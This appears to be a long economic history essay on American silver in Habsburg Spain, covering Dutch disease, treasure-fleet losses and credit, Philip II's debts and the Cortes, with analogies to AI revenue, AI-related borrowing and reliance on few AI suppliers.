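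He then divided the index for traded goods by the index for non-traded goods. When this ratio falls, the country has become more expensive compared with its competitors, which economists call a real appreciation. A modern currency can appreciate on the foreign exchange market, but when countries all use silver as money, the appreciation has to come through prices.

The ratio was very volatile, so Drelichman analyzed it with a switching regression. This method assumes that a series moves between a few hidden states, each with its own average, and estimates both the averages and the dates of the switches. Drelichman did not include the date the mines opened in the model, so an estimated switch at about that time would be evidence for Dutch disease.

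The method failed on the full period from 1501 to 1650. With few states it put almost every year in the same one, and with many it switched nearly every year. Drelichman blamed poor data before 1525 and the plagues, fiscal crises and copper money of the seventeenth century. He limited the analysis to 1531–1600 and required the series to pass through a third state before it could return to an earlier one, which ruled out rapid switching back and forth. The results were as follows:

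| Region | Period when traded goods were relatively cheap | Ratio compared with the middle state |
|---|---|---|
| New Castile | 1550–1580 | 11% lower |
| Old Castile and León | 1547 until the 1570s or 1580s | 4.8% lower |
| Valencia | 1554–1577 | 14.2% lower |

The three periods begin within a decade of the silver finds at Potosí and Zacatecas. Few other events could have kept the ratio low for almost thirty years, and Drelichman notes that Spain's population and silver coinage were fairly stable at the time. The regional indexes also contain different goods, so one or two odd prices are unlikely to have produced all three results.

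Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Drelichman chose the shorter period after seeing the longer one fail, which makes a chance result more likely. Hamilton's data contain no rents because the hospitals and monasteries that kept the accounts owned their buildings. Charotti and colleagues do, however, cite a later study that found rising house prices in the same years. In the simple case above, an 11 percent fall in the ratio requires a windfall of about 12 percent of national income, twice Abad and Palma's estimate for the American mines. Other values for the shares would change this result, but either Spaniards were spending silver they did not yet have or something besides silver was affecting the ratio.

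Drelichman favors the first explanation, which also has to account for why the episode ended in the late 1570s, when the ratio recovered while silver imports were still growing. He argues that the crown's defaults of 1575 and 1579 convinced people that they were poorer than they had thought and would pay more tax. This is plausible but hard to test, because no source records what people expected.

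If Dutch disease was at work, it should have been strongest in the places most exposed to the silver. Andalusia, where the treasure ships landed, should therefore provide the best evidence, but it is missing from the data because too few prices survive from before 1550 and there are too many gaps afterward. *Treasure, competitiveness, and institutions* (Bonfatti, Brzezinski and colleagues, 2021) sets out a plan to collect prices city by city in Andalusia, New Castile and Aragon.

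### Wool, cloth and the decline of Burgos

Castile's main export was fine wool. In the early sixteenth century it had more than three million sheep and only about four million people. Merchants in Burgos controlled the trade and sent much of the wool to clothmakers in the Low Countries. Charotti and colleagues cite figures for the port of Santander, where 66 ships a year carried 17,000 sacks of wool around 1570. In 1622, 11 ships carried 605 sacks, 96 percent less wool. The population of Burgos fell from 20,000 in 1575 to 3,000 in 1646.

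Other export industries declined too. Basque ironmakers became uncompetitive, and French crews took over the Newfoundland fisheries in the 1580s. Spain began to import leather goods, iron and alum, which it had once exported. Losing industries that had supplied foreign customers is a decline in the ordinary sense of the word, even though Spain had always exported mostly raw materials and imported manufactured goods. The historian Henry Kamen nevertheless doubted that Spain had declined at all, asking how so undeveloped a country could decline before it had become rich.

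Dutch disease does not explain the wool trade very well. Merchants were still shipping 17,000 sacks a year from Santander some twenty years after non-traded goods became relatively expensive, and the trade collapsed only after relative prices had recovered. The change in relative prices was also smallest in Old Castile, where Burgos lies. Real Instituto Elcano's *The ups and downs of Spain's centuries-long economic development* explains that sheep farming used a lot of land and little labor. Higher wages should therefore have hurt shepherds' employers less than weavers' employers. War is a better explanation, because the Low Countries were in revolt against Spain from the late 1560s.

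The theory suits cloth better, since weaving and finishing needed many workers. According to Charotti and colleagues, the number of silk looms in Seville fell sharply as Spanish prices rose above foreign ones, and guilds of shipwrights and rope makers almost disappeared. But policy also played a part. Spain admitted foreign cloth without duty from 1548, only two years before the appreciation began in New Castile. These imports could well have put weavers out of work, but they can't have caused much of the change that Drelichman measured, because Hamilton's data include hardly any cloth prices.

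Lost exports do lasting damage if an industry learns by producing. Suppose clothmakers abroad become 1 percent more productive each year through experience, while Castile's clothmakers learn nothing for thirty years because they have few orders. By the end, a Castilian weaver produces 26 percent less than a foreign one. Even if Castilian wages then returned to their old level, the customers might not come back. Economists including Paul Krugman have modeled this effect, but nobody has measured how quickly Castilian weavers learned, so its size is unknown.

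### Income compared with a synthetic Spain

As with prices, Charotti and colleagues built a "synthetic Spain" for income per person, matched to the real one from 1400 to 1500, to represent a Spain that received the silver second. It is 73 percent England, 12 percent Sweden, 9 percent Italy and 6 percent France.

| Years | Spain's income per person compared with synthetic Spain |
|---|---|
| 1550–1600, average | 12% higher |
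| 1600 | close to 40% higher |
| 1650–1750, average | 17% lower |
| 1750 | 40% lower |
| 1500–1750, average | 8% lower |

These figures come from the 2022 version of the paper. In the abstract of the final version, published in the *European Economic Review* in 2025, Charotti and colleagues still estimate the 1750 figure at around 40 percent. They give no figure for 1600 in the abstract and say only that Spain did better than other countries for about a century.

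The figure for 1600 is hard to reconcile with the averages. Spain averaged 8 percent below synthetic Spain over all 250 years, which implies that it averaged about 9 percent below in the hundred years the other two averages leave out, 1500–1550 and 1600–1650. If Spain was ahead throughout the sixteenth century, it must have averaged at least 18 percent behind in 1600–1650, immediately after being 40 percent ahead. The lead in 1600 was probably a brief peak, and 12 percent is a better guide to the size of the boom.

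The 40 percent shortfall in 1750 may also be overstated, because it is again a gap in index points. If synthetic Spain had risen from 100 to 140 by 1750 and real Spain stood at 100, the gap would be 40 points, but Spaniards would be only 29 percent poorer than in synthetic Spain.

Charotti and colleagues plot 95 percent confidence intervals but don't give their limits in numbers. They calculated the intervals with conformal inference, which keeps every effect size that, when subtracted from the gaps after 1500, leaves them looking no more unusual than the small mismatches before 1500. The intervals therefore depend on how well the mix matched Spain in the fifteenth century. They don't allow for errors in the income figures, which historians reconstructed from wages, land rents and output records.

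### How far the comparison can be trusted

The estimate is largely a comparison between Spain and England, because the mix draws on only four countries and England makes up nearly three quarters of it. English income per person began to grow steadily in the middle of the seventeenth century, which was unusual in Europe, so a country could fall well behind England without suffering from a resource curse.

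Charotti and colleagues checked how much this matters. With a different series for Spanish income, the mix becomes about half France and half England, and the main pattern remains. It also remains when they leave out one country at a time, although the results for the last hundred years become more erratic. Their finding that Spain's total output was about half that of its synthetic counterpart by 1750 is less robust, because it does not hold when England is left out. They explain this by the importance of the Industrial Revolution, and suggest that without the treasure Spain might have done as well as England. But they ended the study in 1750 to exclude the Industrial Revolution, and whether Spain could have matched England is the question at issue.

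Another problem is that Spain is matched to the other countries over one century, but the match has to hold for another two and a half. Any lasting difference between them during that time, whatever its cause, looks like an effect of silver. Charotti and colleagues moved the starting date to 1440 or 1530, but this does not rule out such differences.

In *Discussion*, comments for a seminar at the Bank of Spain, Campos (2023) raised three objections. First, silver was not the only thing to arrive after 1492, so the same calculation could be read as measuring the effect of the potato, or of colonization as a whole. Second, silver arrived gradually, whereas the method assumes a sudden change at a known date. Third, the comparison countries also received silver, in different amounts, so the estimated effect depends on the weight given to each country.

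The last objection can be put into numbers. For illustration, Campos supposes that Italy received 0.3 of Spain's dose of silver, England 0.2 and Sweden 0.1. If France also received 0.2, synthetic Spain's dose was

0.73 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.06 × 0.2 ≈ 0.20,

and the estimate captures about 80 percent of silver's full effect on income. With the weights that Charotti and colleagues used for prices, it would capture 83 percent. On these invented doses the distortion is small. But the calculation assumes that silver worked in the same direction everywhere. Chen, Palma and Ward (2026), in *Goldilocks*, find that American metals promoted growth in the countries that received them second, while financial crises after lost shipments did lasting harm to Spain. If so, part of the gap in 1750 is England's gain and not Spain's loss.

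There is good evidence that Spain first gained on its neighbors and then fell behind. The size of the later shortfall is uncertain, and the method can't show which of silver's effects caused it.

### War, plague and other explanations

*The rise and fall of Spain (1270–1850)* (Álvarez-Nogal and Prados de la Escosura, 2013) describes a turning point around 1600. Before then, Spain had plenty of land, fairly high wages, and an economy led by towns and trade. Afterward it was more crowded and agricultural, with low wages. This change is consistent with a loss of export industries, but other causes could also have produced it.

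War is the most obvious rival explanation. Spain fought for decades to keep its European possessions, and Real Instituto Elcano names the cost of that empire as a probable cause of decline. Charotti and colleagues reply that American silver made the wars affordable, so war was a consequence of the treasure. That is reasonable, but it weakens the case for Dutch disease in particular. If silver ruined Castile by paying for armies and leaving taxpayers to cover the debts, the damage did not have to come through weavers' wages.

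Plague struck in 1597–1602 and again in 1647–52. Hamilton believed that Spain lost a quarter of its people, nearly all of them to plague. The historian Vicente Pérez Moreda later showed that Hamilton's figures came from the regions that suffered most, and put the loss from plague at 8 percent at most. The crown also expelled the *moriscos*, Spaniards of Muslim descent, between 1609 and 1614, and Valencia lost about a third of its population as a result. In Drelichman's model, a loss of population makes labor scarce and raises the relative price of non-traded goods, just as a windfall does, so relative prices after 1597 can't be used to tell the two causes apart. But the plague came too late to explain the appreciation of the 1550s.

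The historian Regina Grafe argued that Spain was a weak, divided state with fragmented markets. Charotti and colleagues answer that Spanish markets were no more fragmented than others of the time, that geography accounted for most of the fragmentation, and that the crown could raise about as much tax as other western European rulers. Their main evidence on markets concerns eighteenth-century wheat, so it is less informative about the years around 1600, when the decline began.

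Daron Acemoglu and colleagues traced the difference to medieval institutions that limited rulers more in England and the Netherlands than in Spain. According to Charotti and colleagues, parliaments in Spain and Portugal met as often as England's until the seventeenth century, and Iberian rulers could borrow more cheaply than English ones until the second half of that century. They attribute the later weakening of the Cortes to the treasure. They also reject the idea that Catholicism held Spain back, since Catholic Belgium was the second country to industrialize.

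Álvarez-Nogal and Prados de la Escosura (2007), in *The decline of Spain (1500–1850)*, found that Spain's regions developed too differently for Castile's history to represent the whole country's. National averages hide these differences, which could help to test the rival explanations for the decline in exports. Dutch disease should have hurt exporters most where silver income was spent, while the loss of the Flemish market should have hurt the wool towns regardless of where the silver was spent.

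Dutch disease probably weakened Castile's manufacturers for about thirty years. The wool trade collapsed more because of war, and the long stagnation must have had a cause that outlasted the rise in relative prices, such as lost skills, debt or worse government.

### A country that lives on AI income

A country whose companies sell AI to the rest of the world could develop the same problem. The companies' owners and staff would spend much of the money from foreign customers at home, which would raise local wages and prices. If the country's currency floats, it could also appreciate within weeks. Suppose a manufacturer there sells a machine abroad for 100, of which 90 covers costs at home. If the currency rises by 11 percent, the same foreign price brings in only 90, which leaves no profit.

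The income would have to be large compared with the economy. OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion in November 2026 was less than 0.2 percent of the United States' annual output of more than $30 trillion. Even if AI companies earned several times that from foreigners, the income would be far below the 6 percent that American mines represented for Spain. A small country with one very successful AI supplier could reach that share much sooner.

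AI investment is already much larger than AI income. The spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026 could exceed 2 percent of US output, although not all of it is for AI and part of it pays for foreign equipment. As in Drelichman's model, people are spending heavily before the income they expect arrives. The dollar could therefore appreciate before most of that income arrives. It would be hard to attribute the appreciation to AI, because interest rates, tariffs and government borrowing also move the dollar.

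AI also competes with other industries for resources, which silver mining did not do in Spain. Drelichman could leave mining out of Spain's labor market because people in the Americas did that work. A data center needs electricity, construction workers and equipment that other firms could use. Memory chips are the clearest example so far, since makers of phones and computers have to compete with data centers for them. This is crowding out, but it differs from Dutch disease because phone makers everywhere face the same chip prices. A factory can't easily buy electricity from another continent, though, so if data centers raise power prices in one country, its manufacturers lose ground to foreign ones. American voters have complained about utility bills, but their complaints don't show that factories have lost orders.

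AI developers may outbid other employers for a small number of specialists, but the fall in hiring of young American programmers suggests that ordinary technical workers have not become scarce. A chemical company should find them easier to hire than in 2021.

The most important difference is in productivity. Silver gave a Castilian weaver no faster way to weave. AI can help a machine maker to design, test and sell its products, so the industry that raises exporters' costs may also raise their output. In Drelichman's model this is an increase in Z_T. With capital fixed, the number of workers an exporter wants to employ is proportional to

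(P × Z_T / w)^(1/(1−α)),

where P is the world price of the product and w is the wage. If α is two thirds and wages rise by 11 percent, employment in the export industry falls by 27 percent. If AI also makes the industry 11 percent more productive, employment does not fall at all. If it makes the industry 5 percent more productive, employment falls by 15 percent.

This protection depends on who else has the same AI. A machine maker in another country can usually buy the same model on the same day. If every producer becomes 11 percent more productive and competition lowers the world price by the same proportion, P × Z_T does not change, and the exporter in the AI-rich country again loses 27 percent of its workers. People everywhere get cheaper machines, and the AI-rich country is still richer, but its machine makers are no better protected than Castile's weavers were. To be protected, they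 would need to use AI better than their competitors or get the newest models earlier.

Workers who leave an export industry may also have fewer jobs to move into. In Drelichman's model they move into non-traded work, where rising demand has increased pay. Bookkeeping and legal advice used to be partly non-traded because clients wanted someone nearby, but an AI system in another country can now do some of that work. Building, nursing and cooking remain local. An engineer who loses a job at a machine maker might find only these jobs available, and would probably lose more skill than a weaver who became a barber.

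## The treasure fleets: credit, output and royal default

Dutch disease harms an economy over years, but dependence on American silver also exposed Spain to sudden losses. In September 1628, near Havana, the Dutch privateer Piet Heyn captured a Spanish fleet carrying about 80 tons of silver. Hurricanes and navigational errors sank many other cargoes. Merchants had counted on this silver to settle their debts, and the crown had often promised its share to bankers before the ships arrived.

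### What a lost cargo did to the economy

The effect of money on output is hard to measure because output usually affects money too. But when a hurricane off Cuba sank silver bound for Spain, the loss had nothing to do with the state of Spain's economy. In *The vagaries of the sea*, Brzezinski, Chen and colleagues (2024) used such losses as a natural experiment, which works somewhat like a randomized trial. They found losses in 33 of the 280 years from 1531 to 1810. The average loss was 4.1 percent of Spain's money stock, and the largest was 14 percent.

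They then estimated, for up to five years after each loss,

change in output after h years = α_h + β_h × S + effects of other conditions,

where S is the silver lost as a percentage of the money stock, and β_h is the effect of losing 1 percent. The other conditions include Spain's wars, the temperature and any silver that salvagers recovered. Putting prices, wages or interest rates in place of output gives the other results in the table.

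| | Effect of losing 1 percent of the money stock |
|---|---|
| Total output | 1% lower after a year, back to normal after four |
| Fine cloth made in Segovia | 2% lower at once and for two more years |
| Cloth brought into Toledo | 2–4% lower, after a delay |
| Livestock of Castile's main sheep owners' association | 7% lower within a year |
| Interest rates on merchants' loans | 1–2 points higher for about three years |
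| Wages | 1% lower at once |
| Consumer prices | 1% lower, but only after three years |

The estimated fall in output was as high as 1.3 percent in early drafts, but it is about 1 percent in the version the journal accepted. If the effect was proportional to the size of the loss, an average disaster lowered output a year later by about 4 percent.

Historians inferred Spain's total output from wages, land rents and prices, so when wages fall at once and prices don't, the estimate falls even if people are producing as much as before. Brzezinski and colleagues also removed a component based on city populations, which made the estimated fall about a third larger. The cloth figures are a useful check because they don't depend on this method. But they cover only part of the period (Segovia's begin in 1699), and Toledo's partly reflect what bidders expected, because they come from auctions of the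 right to collect a cloth tax. All three series fell, so output probably did decline, though the figure of 1 percent is less certain.

The disasters also destroyed ships and killed sailors, which could have hurt the economy apart from the loss of silver. Brzezinski and colleagues therefore looked at 14 disasters on the outward voyage, when the fleets carried goods but little silver. Some killed more than a thousand people, yet Spanish output, prices, wages and interest rates did not respond. The results for silver losses also hold without the cargoes lost to enemies, so wars don't explain them either.

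### How the loss reached the weavers

In the textile trade, a merchant typically bought wool, thread, soap and olive oil, supplied them to weavers working at home or in small shops, and sold the finished cloth. In seventeenth-century Toledo, one merchant commonly supplied between 100 and 200 producers. In another case, 100 master silk weavers, whose work supported 8,000 people, depended on ten or twelve large merchants for all their silk.

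The merchants relied on credit. Inventories of 149 Toledo merchant households show that the average household had assets worth 2.2 times its net worth. Merchants settled their debts at fairs by canceling out what they owed each other and paying the balance in coin. When a fleet was lost, some merchants could not pay, and nobody knew in advance which ones. Lenders became cautious, merchants bought less thread and wool, and weavers had less to weave.

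Interest rates understate how scarce credit became. They did not rise in the year of the loss, although cloth production fell at once. Brzezinski and colleagues think that lenders at first refused most borrowers instead of charging them more, and merchants' letters support this. In February 1568, ten months after a storm destroyed about 7 percent of the money stock, one merchant complained that no credit was available at the fairs. Even a delay could make credit scarce. In November 1553, when the fleet was late, a merchant in Seville wrote that the only loans still on offer cost 60 percent a year.

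The rest of the damage came from prices that were slow to fall. With less money in the country, people could have bought as much cloth as before only if its price had fallen. The prices of thread, soap and olive oil dropped quickly because merchants had stopped buying them, but the price of finished cloth hardly moved. Customers short of coin bought less, so weavers lost work even when their merchant could still get credit.

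Merchants who lost silver were poorer as well as short of cash, and Brzezinski and colleagues say they cannot easily separate how much each contributed to the decline. Unskilled farmworkers' pay fell the most, by about 4 percent for a loss of 1 percent of the money stock. One plausible reason is that many weavers were villagers who looked for farm work when they ran out of thread.

### How Philip II borrowed

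Merchants owned most of the silver on the fleets, but the crown depended heavily on the rest. Drelichman and Voth (2010), in *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II*, find that by 1596 silver taxes, chiefly the royal fifth, supplied a quarter of the crown's revenue. In some years their share was 40 percent, and in others almost nothing. Most other taxes yielded about the same amount each year, because cities and private collectors had agreed to pay a fixed sum. Almost all the variation in royal income therefore came from silver.

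Philip's soldiers in Flanders needed their pay in local money throughout the year, but silver reached Spain in only one or two large convoys a year. He bridged the gap with *asientos*, short-term loans from bankers. Genoese bankers supplied about two thirds of them by value. A banker would deliver money to the army in Flanders month by month and collect repayment in Spain later. The median asiento earned the banker 14 percent a year, and many earned more than 20 percent. Part of this return was a fee for changing currencies and moving money across Europe, rather than compensation for the risk that the king wouldn't pay.

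The crown's long-term bonds (*juros*) were much cheaper, at about 7 percent. A specific tax, such as Seville's sales tax, backed each bond, and the holder collected the interest directly from whoever administered that tax. Philip never defaulted on these bonds, but he could normally issue them only against taxes that the Cortes had approved for the purpose, and income from silver was too irregular to qualify.

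The crown spent most of the money on war. Drelichman and Voth reconstructed its accounts from tax records, military histories and 416 loan contracts. The table gives yearly averages in millions of ducats.

| | 1566–1574 | 1575–1584 | 1585–1596 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| Military spending | 3.4 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Other spending | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Interest and repayments | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
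| Balance | −1.9 | +0.8 | −2.7 |
| Debt outstanding | 30.4 | 37.4 | 54.1 |

The war against the Dutch rebels was the largest expense. The Army of Flanders cost 77 million ducats between 1566 and 1596, 53 percent of all military spending. The Armada, the fleet that Philip sent against England in 1588, cost about ten million ducats to equip. That was about one year's revenue by Drelichman and Voth's own figures, though they describe it as two. After the Armada's defeat, the crown spent a similar sum rebuilding the navy.

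### Four payment stops

Philip suspended payments on his short-term loans in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596. The first two suspensions mainly concerned debts his father, Charles V, had owed to German bankers. The Fuggers accepted crown property in settlement, including the administration of the mercury mines at Almadén, while the Welsers never lent to the crown again.

The suspension of payments in 1575 was the largest. The year before, military spending alone had exceeded the crown's revenue by 25 percent, silver income had dipped, and the Cortes was delaying a tax increase. Philip stopped paying on 14.6 million ducats of loans, about two years' revenue. Nobody lent to him again until he and his bankers settled in 1577. The settlement converted the loans into long-term bonds worth, on average, 62 percent of what he owed. Bankers who held juros as security recovered almost 80 percent, and those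 without security recovered little more than half. The bankers also had to lend him another five million ducats.

In 1596 Philip stopped payments on seven million ducats. The silver fleets had failed to sail in 1594, and the next year's shipments did not make up the shortfall. The settlement took only a year, and he repaid 80 percent.

In *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, Drelichman and Voth explain why Philip II settled with his creditors. No court could force a king to pay, but he could not fight for long without credit. The Genoese lent in overlapping partnerships and held securities belonging to one another. A Genoese banker who lent to Philip during a suspension of payments risked losing the securities that the others held. Lenders outside the group had no securities at stake, but they had reason to fear that Philip would default on them next.

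Lost cargoes were only weakly linked to royal defaults. Brzezinski and colleagues list 11 debt crises between 1557 and 1700, seven of them within five years of a maritime disaster. But disasters were so common that almost half the years in that period fell within five years of one, so we would expect about five of the 11 crises to do so by chance. The largest of Philip's defaults came eight years after the last recorded disaster. The defaults also don't explain the falls in output, because the estimates barely change after allowing for them. The crown's revenue was only about 3 to 5 percent of the economy, and the crown spent much of it abroad.

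### Insolvent or short of cash?

Drelichman and Voth argue that Philip was illiquid, meaning that he could afford his debts over time but sometimes didn't have the cash when a payment was due. Historians had long thought that he was insolvent and owed more than he could ever repay. I. A. A. Thompson described an "unbridgeable gap" between his income and his unavoidable spending, and Fernand Braudel thought only irrational bankers would have kept lending to him.

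They test this by asking how much debt the crown could have carried indefinitely:

sustainable debt = surplus before debt payments / (interest rate − growth rate of revenue),

with debt and surplus both measured as multiples of yearly revenue. Between 1565 and 1596 the surplus averaged 31.5 percent of revenue, the interest rate was 9.4 percent and revenue grew by 3.37 percent a year. The sustainable debt was therefore 0.315 / (0.094 − 0.0337), or 5.2 times revenue. Actual debt averaged 5.5 times revenue, only slightly more.

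This result depends heavily on revenue growth. Revenue had grown because Philip doubled the sales taxes in the 1570s, introduced new excises in the 1590s and received more silver, and none of these could continue forever. If lenders had expected growth of only 1 percent a year, the same formula would give a sustainable debt of 3.8 times revenue, and Philip's debt would have been far above that. Silver's share of royal revenue fell to around 11 percent in the seventeenth century, and the crown had seven more debt crises by 1700.

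The defaults did little to reduce the debt. The losses imposed on bankers in 1575 and 1596 totaled about seven million ducats, while the debt rose by 41 million between 1565 and 1596. The recovery after 1577 suggests that the crown's shortage of money was temporary. With higher taxes and a lull in the fighting, its income soon covered its spending and debt payments.

The bankers' behavior is further evidence that they weren't fools. In *Risk Sharing with the Monarch* (Drelichman and Voth 2011), the average asiento promised about 20 percent a year and returned 11.6 percent after late payments and defaults, compared with 7 percent on juros. The 11.6 percent figure is rough because it subtracts a share of the money lent from a yearly return, which is accurate only if loans lasted about a year. Still, lenders did not charge the king more after the 1575 default, and until the early 1590s at least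 half of the money came from families who had lent to him before it.

The older view is wrong about the bankers and probably about 1575. Philip's debts were less clearly sustainable than Drelichman and Voth's title implies, because sustaining them depended on growth that the crown could not count on.

### Loans tied to the fleet's arrival

The king and his bankers knew a fleet might be late, and many of their contracts specified what would happen if it was. Of the 435 asientos Drelichman and Voth studied, 285 had terms that could change with events or at one party's choice.

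In 1566 Lucian Centurion and Agustin Spinola agreed to deliver 38,000 ducats in Flanders in May and 57,000 in September. The king was to repay them in August. If the first silver fleet had not arrived by the end of July, he could pay later, with a penalty of 1 percent a month. The bankers would earn 24.1 percent a year if he paid on time but 15.6 percent if the fleet was late. The loan therefore cost the king less when he was short of money. The bankers also held a juro that they could sell if he didn't pay at all.

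More often the king paid for the extra time. In 1591 Tomás Fiesco agreed to lend 195,000 ducats in monthly installments, to be repaid from that year's fleet. If the king did not pay within 30 days of the fleet's arrival, Fiesco could stop the remaining installments and still collect what he was owed, from other taxes if necessary. That outcome was better for Fiesco, but it gave the king about another year to repay part of the loan. Among the 260 contracts whose outcomes Drelichman and Voth could compare, the change in terms favored the bankers in 145 and the king in 66. Philip seems to have cared more about avoiding a sudden demand for cash than about the cost of the loan.

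Contracts like these need an event that both sides can observe and neither can fake. A fleet's arrival was ideal because it happened in public view at Seville. The outcome of a war was much harder to write into a loan, so when the fighting went badly, the king had no clause to rely on. He stopped payments and renegotiated with all his lenders at once. Drelichman and Voth regard the defaults as an unwritten part of the same insurance, which bankers had already charged for. Bankers who recovered half their money might have disagreed, but this view fits the steady interest rates after 1575.

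### Borrowing against expected AI income

AI companies and their suppliers are also spending money they expect to earn later. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). This is about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the same companies' debts and other commitments, including leases, promised purchases and guarantees, exceed $4 trillion. Much of that sum doesn't appear on their balance sheets as debt, and some of it may never fall due.

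Some of the income that should repay this money has to come from AI developers, who rent computing power from the cloud companies. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss exceeded its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it needs more cash from investors to keep paying its bills. The cloud companies are in a stronger position than developers whose only business is AI, because they also earn money from advertising, retail or ordinary software, much as Philip had sales taxes as well as silver.

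In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a developer that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. A loss at one company can then spread to its suppliers, lenders and shareholders, much as one merchant's failure could leave others unable to settle their debts at a fair. In one week of November 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index, lost more than $4 trillion in market value, but prices partly recovered and the Bank found that little of the trouble had spread to other markets.

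A late fleet usually caused only a temporary shortage, because ships that missed one year could sail the next. AI income might also come late, but it might never be large enough to cover the debt. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 6 percent to build data centers that will work for five years, and repays about $24 billion a year. If the data centers earn $30 billion a year but open a year late, the company can borrow to make the first payment. Even at 14 percent, the median cost of an asiento, it could repay the extra loan from its earnings and have money left over. If the data centers earn only $20 billion a year, another loan would only postpone the loss.

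We can't yet tell which case is closer to the truth. Demand for AI has grown quickly, but the price of work of a given quality keeps falling, and older chips will have to compete with newer ones. Philip's bankers faced less uncertainty about prices, because they knew roughly what silver would be worth when it arrived.

Today, shareholders bear part of this risk. They earn less when AI income disappoints, just as Centurion and Spinola would have earned less if the fleet had been late. A bond normally requires the same payment whatever happens, so companies lose some of this protection as they replace shares or retained profits with bonds. A bond whose payments depended on AI revenue could restore it, but revenue is much harder to verify than the arrival of a fleet, because accountants have to decide what counts as revenue.

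### A credit bust without a lost shipment

A wreck removed coins from Spain's money stock, but an AI bust would not directly shrink the money stock. When a company sells a bond, investors' bank deposits move to the company and then to its builders and chip suppliers. If the company later defaults, the investors lose their claim, but the deposits are still in somebody's account.

Credit could still become scarce, as it did for Toledo's merchants. Banks that lost money might lend less. Since modern banks create deposits when they lend, the money stock could grow more slowly or shrink. Builders and equipment makers would lose orders. If wages and prices were slow to fall, other employers would not hire everyone who lost a job, and output would drop.

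A central bank can respond by cutting interest rates and lending to banks, whereas Philip II could only wait for the next fleet. But responding may be harder now than a few years ago. The Bank of England says that war in the Middle East has raised energy prices, inflation and interest rates, and that governments with high debts have less room to help in a crisis. It adds that the AI boom may also be pushing up interest rates around the world. If so, other borrowers are already paying more because of the boom, although this effect is much weaker than the credit shortage after a shipwreck.

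### Dependence on a few AI suppliers

An interruption in the supply of AI would also resemble a lost fleet in that many people depend on a few suppliers. Ten or twelve merchants could stop the work of 8,000 people because nobody else supplied the silk. Many firms now rely on a handful of AI companies, and a fault, a cyberattack or a government order could cut them all off at once.

Some of the best evidence on reliance on outside AI suppliers comes from finance. In a survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers' AI was present in 53 percent of the systems that financial firms rated as highly important, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many suppliers there were, or whether the firms could manage without them. EconoTimes reports in *ECB finds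 shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) that European Central Bank researchers studied the danger of relying on the same few suppliers. They concluded that banks can share a risk even if one uses the technology for credit scoring and another for detecting fraud.

AI looks more fragile than silver in one respect. Spain had a stock of coins, so losing a whole year's shipment in a wreck usually reduced its money supply by only a few percent. Automated cognitive labor can't be stored, so a firm that needs an answer during an outage gets nothing until the service returns.

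AI is safer in other respects. The silver on a sunken ship was often gone for good, while a failed data center can start working again within hours. A firm can also arrange to use a second supplier, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. This works well if only a few firms need to switch. If a supplier with 40 percent of the market failed, the others would immediately have to produce two thirds more, and they are unlikely to have that much spare computing power.

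Lasting damage would therefore require a long interruption, or one that hit several suppliers at once. If an outage stopped banks from making payments, people couldn't spend the money they had. In the equation of exchange, that is a fall in velocity rather than in the money supply, and it can reduce output just as a loss of coin did. The Bank of England plans to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms withstand cyberattacks and loss of service, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

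## The Cortes of Castile: taxpayers' power when the crown has other income

Philip II's bankers lent to him partly because Castile could pay more tax, but he needed the consent of the Cortes to collect much of it. The Cortes, made up of representatives of 18 major cities, had to approve direct taxes (*servicios*), the sales tax (*alcabala*) and a few smaller sources of income. Drelichman and Voth calculate that these sources produced 43 percent of the crown's revenue between 1555 and 1596. Philip could take his share of American silver and money from the Church without asking anyone in Castile.

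Because the king needed their consent to raise taxes, the cities negotiated over the size of each increase, attached conditions, and kept debating if he offered too little in return. Inflation helped them because many taxes were fixed sums that bought less every decade, so the king had to keep asking for more. Control over taxes also let the Cortes limit how many juros he could sell.

Many economists and political scientists think that a ruler who relies on oil or mineral revenue has less reason to bargain like this. He asks for less in taxes, which weakens taxpayers' ability to make demands of him. This is the political form of the resource curse, and Drelichman and Voth argue that Castile suffered from it.

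One of their examples predates the silver of Potosí. Around 1520, Charles V needed a fleet so he could go and claim the crown of the Holy Roman Empire. The Cortes voted him the money, but the cities accused him of buying votes and disowned their representatives. They then revolted, in what became known as the *Comunidades*, and kept him from collecting the tax. He sailed anyway and paid for the voyage with gold looted from the Aztecs.

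### Two standoffs over taxes

In 1574 Philip asked the Cortes to triple the fixed sums that city governments paid him as sales tax. These came to only 2 or 3 percent of sales, though by law he could take 10 percent. He threatened to end the arrangement and collect the full 10 percent himself. The representatives knew that he had no administration that could do this, so they refused to give way. In 1575, with the tax still unsettled, he stopped payments on his short-term loans.

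The Cortes eventually doubled the tax and added an extra levy for two years. It won few concessions and no control over how the king spent the money.

Drelichman and Voth date this deal differently in their two studies. In the 2010 article, the two sides compromised in 1575, just too late to prevent the default. In the 2008 chapter, the Cortes gave in only after unpaid Spanish soldiers had sacked the loyal city of Antwerp in 1576. If the deal came first, the sack could not have frightened the Cortes into it. The 2008 chapter also suggests that the default put pressure on prominent citizens who had lent to the crown. That pressure was probably weaker than it sounds, since citizens mostly held juros, which Philip kept paying.

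The second standoff came in 1590, after the defeat of the Armada. Philip asked for new excise taxes, the *millones*, to defend Castile against an English invasion. The Cortes obtained more this time, limiting his power to impose other levies on the cities and gaining some control over royal spending for the first time. Each grant lasted several years. The cities collected the money and were supposed to hand it over only if the king had kept the terms of the previous agreement. A commission dominated by the cities' representatives was to check whether he had kept them.

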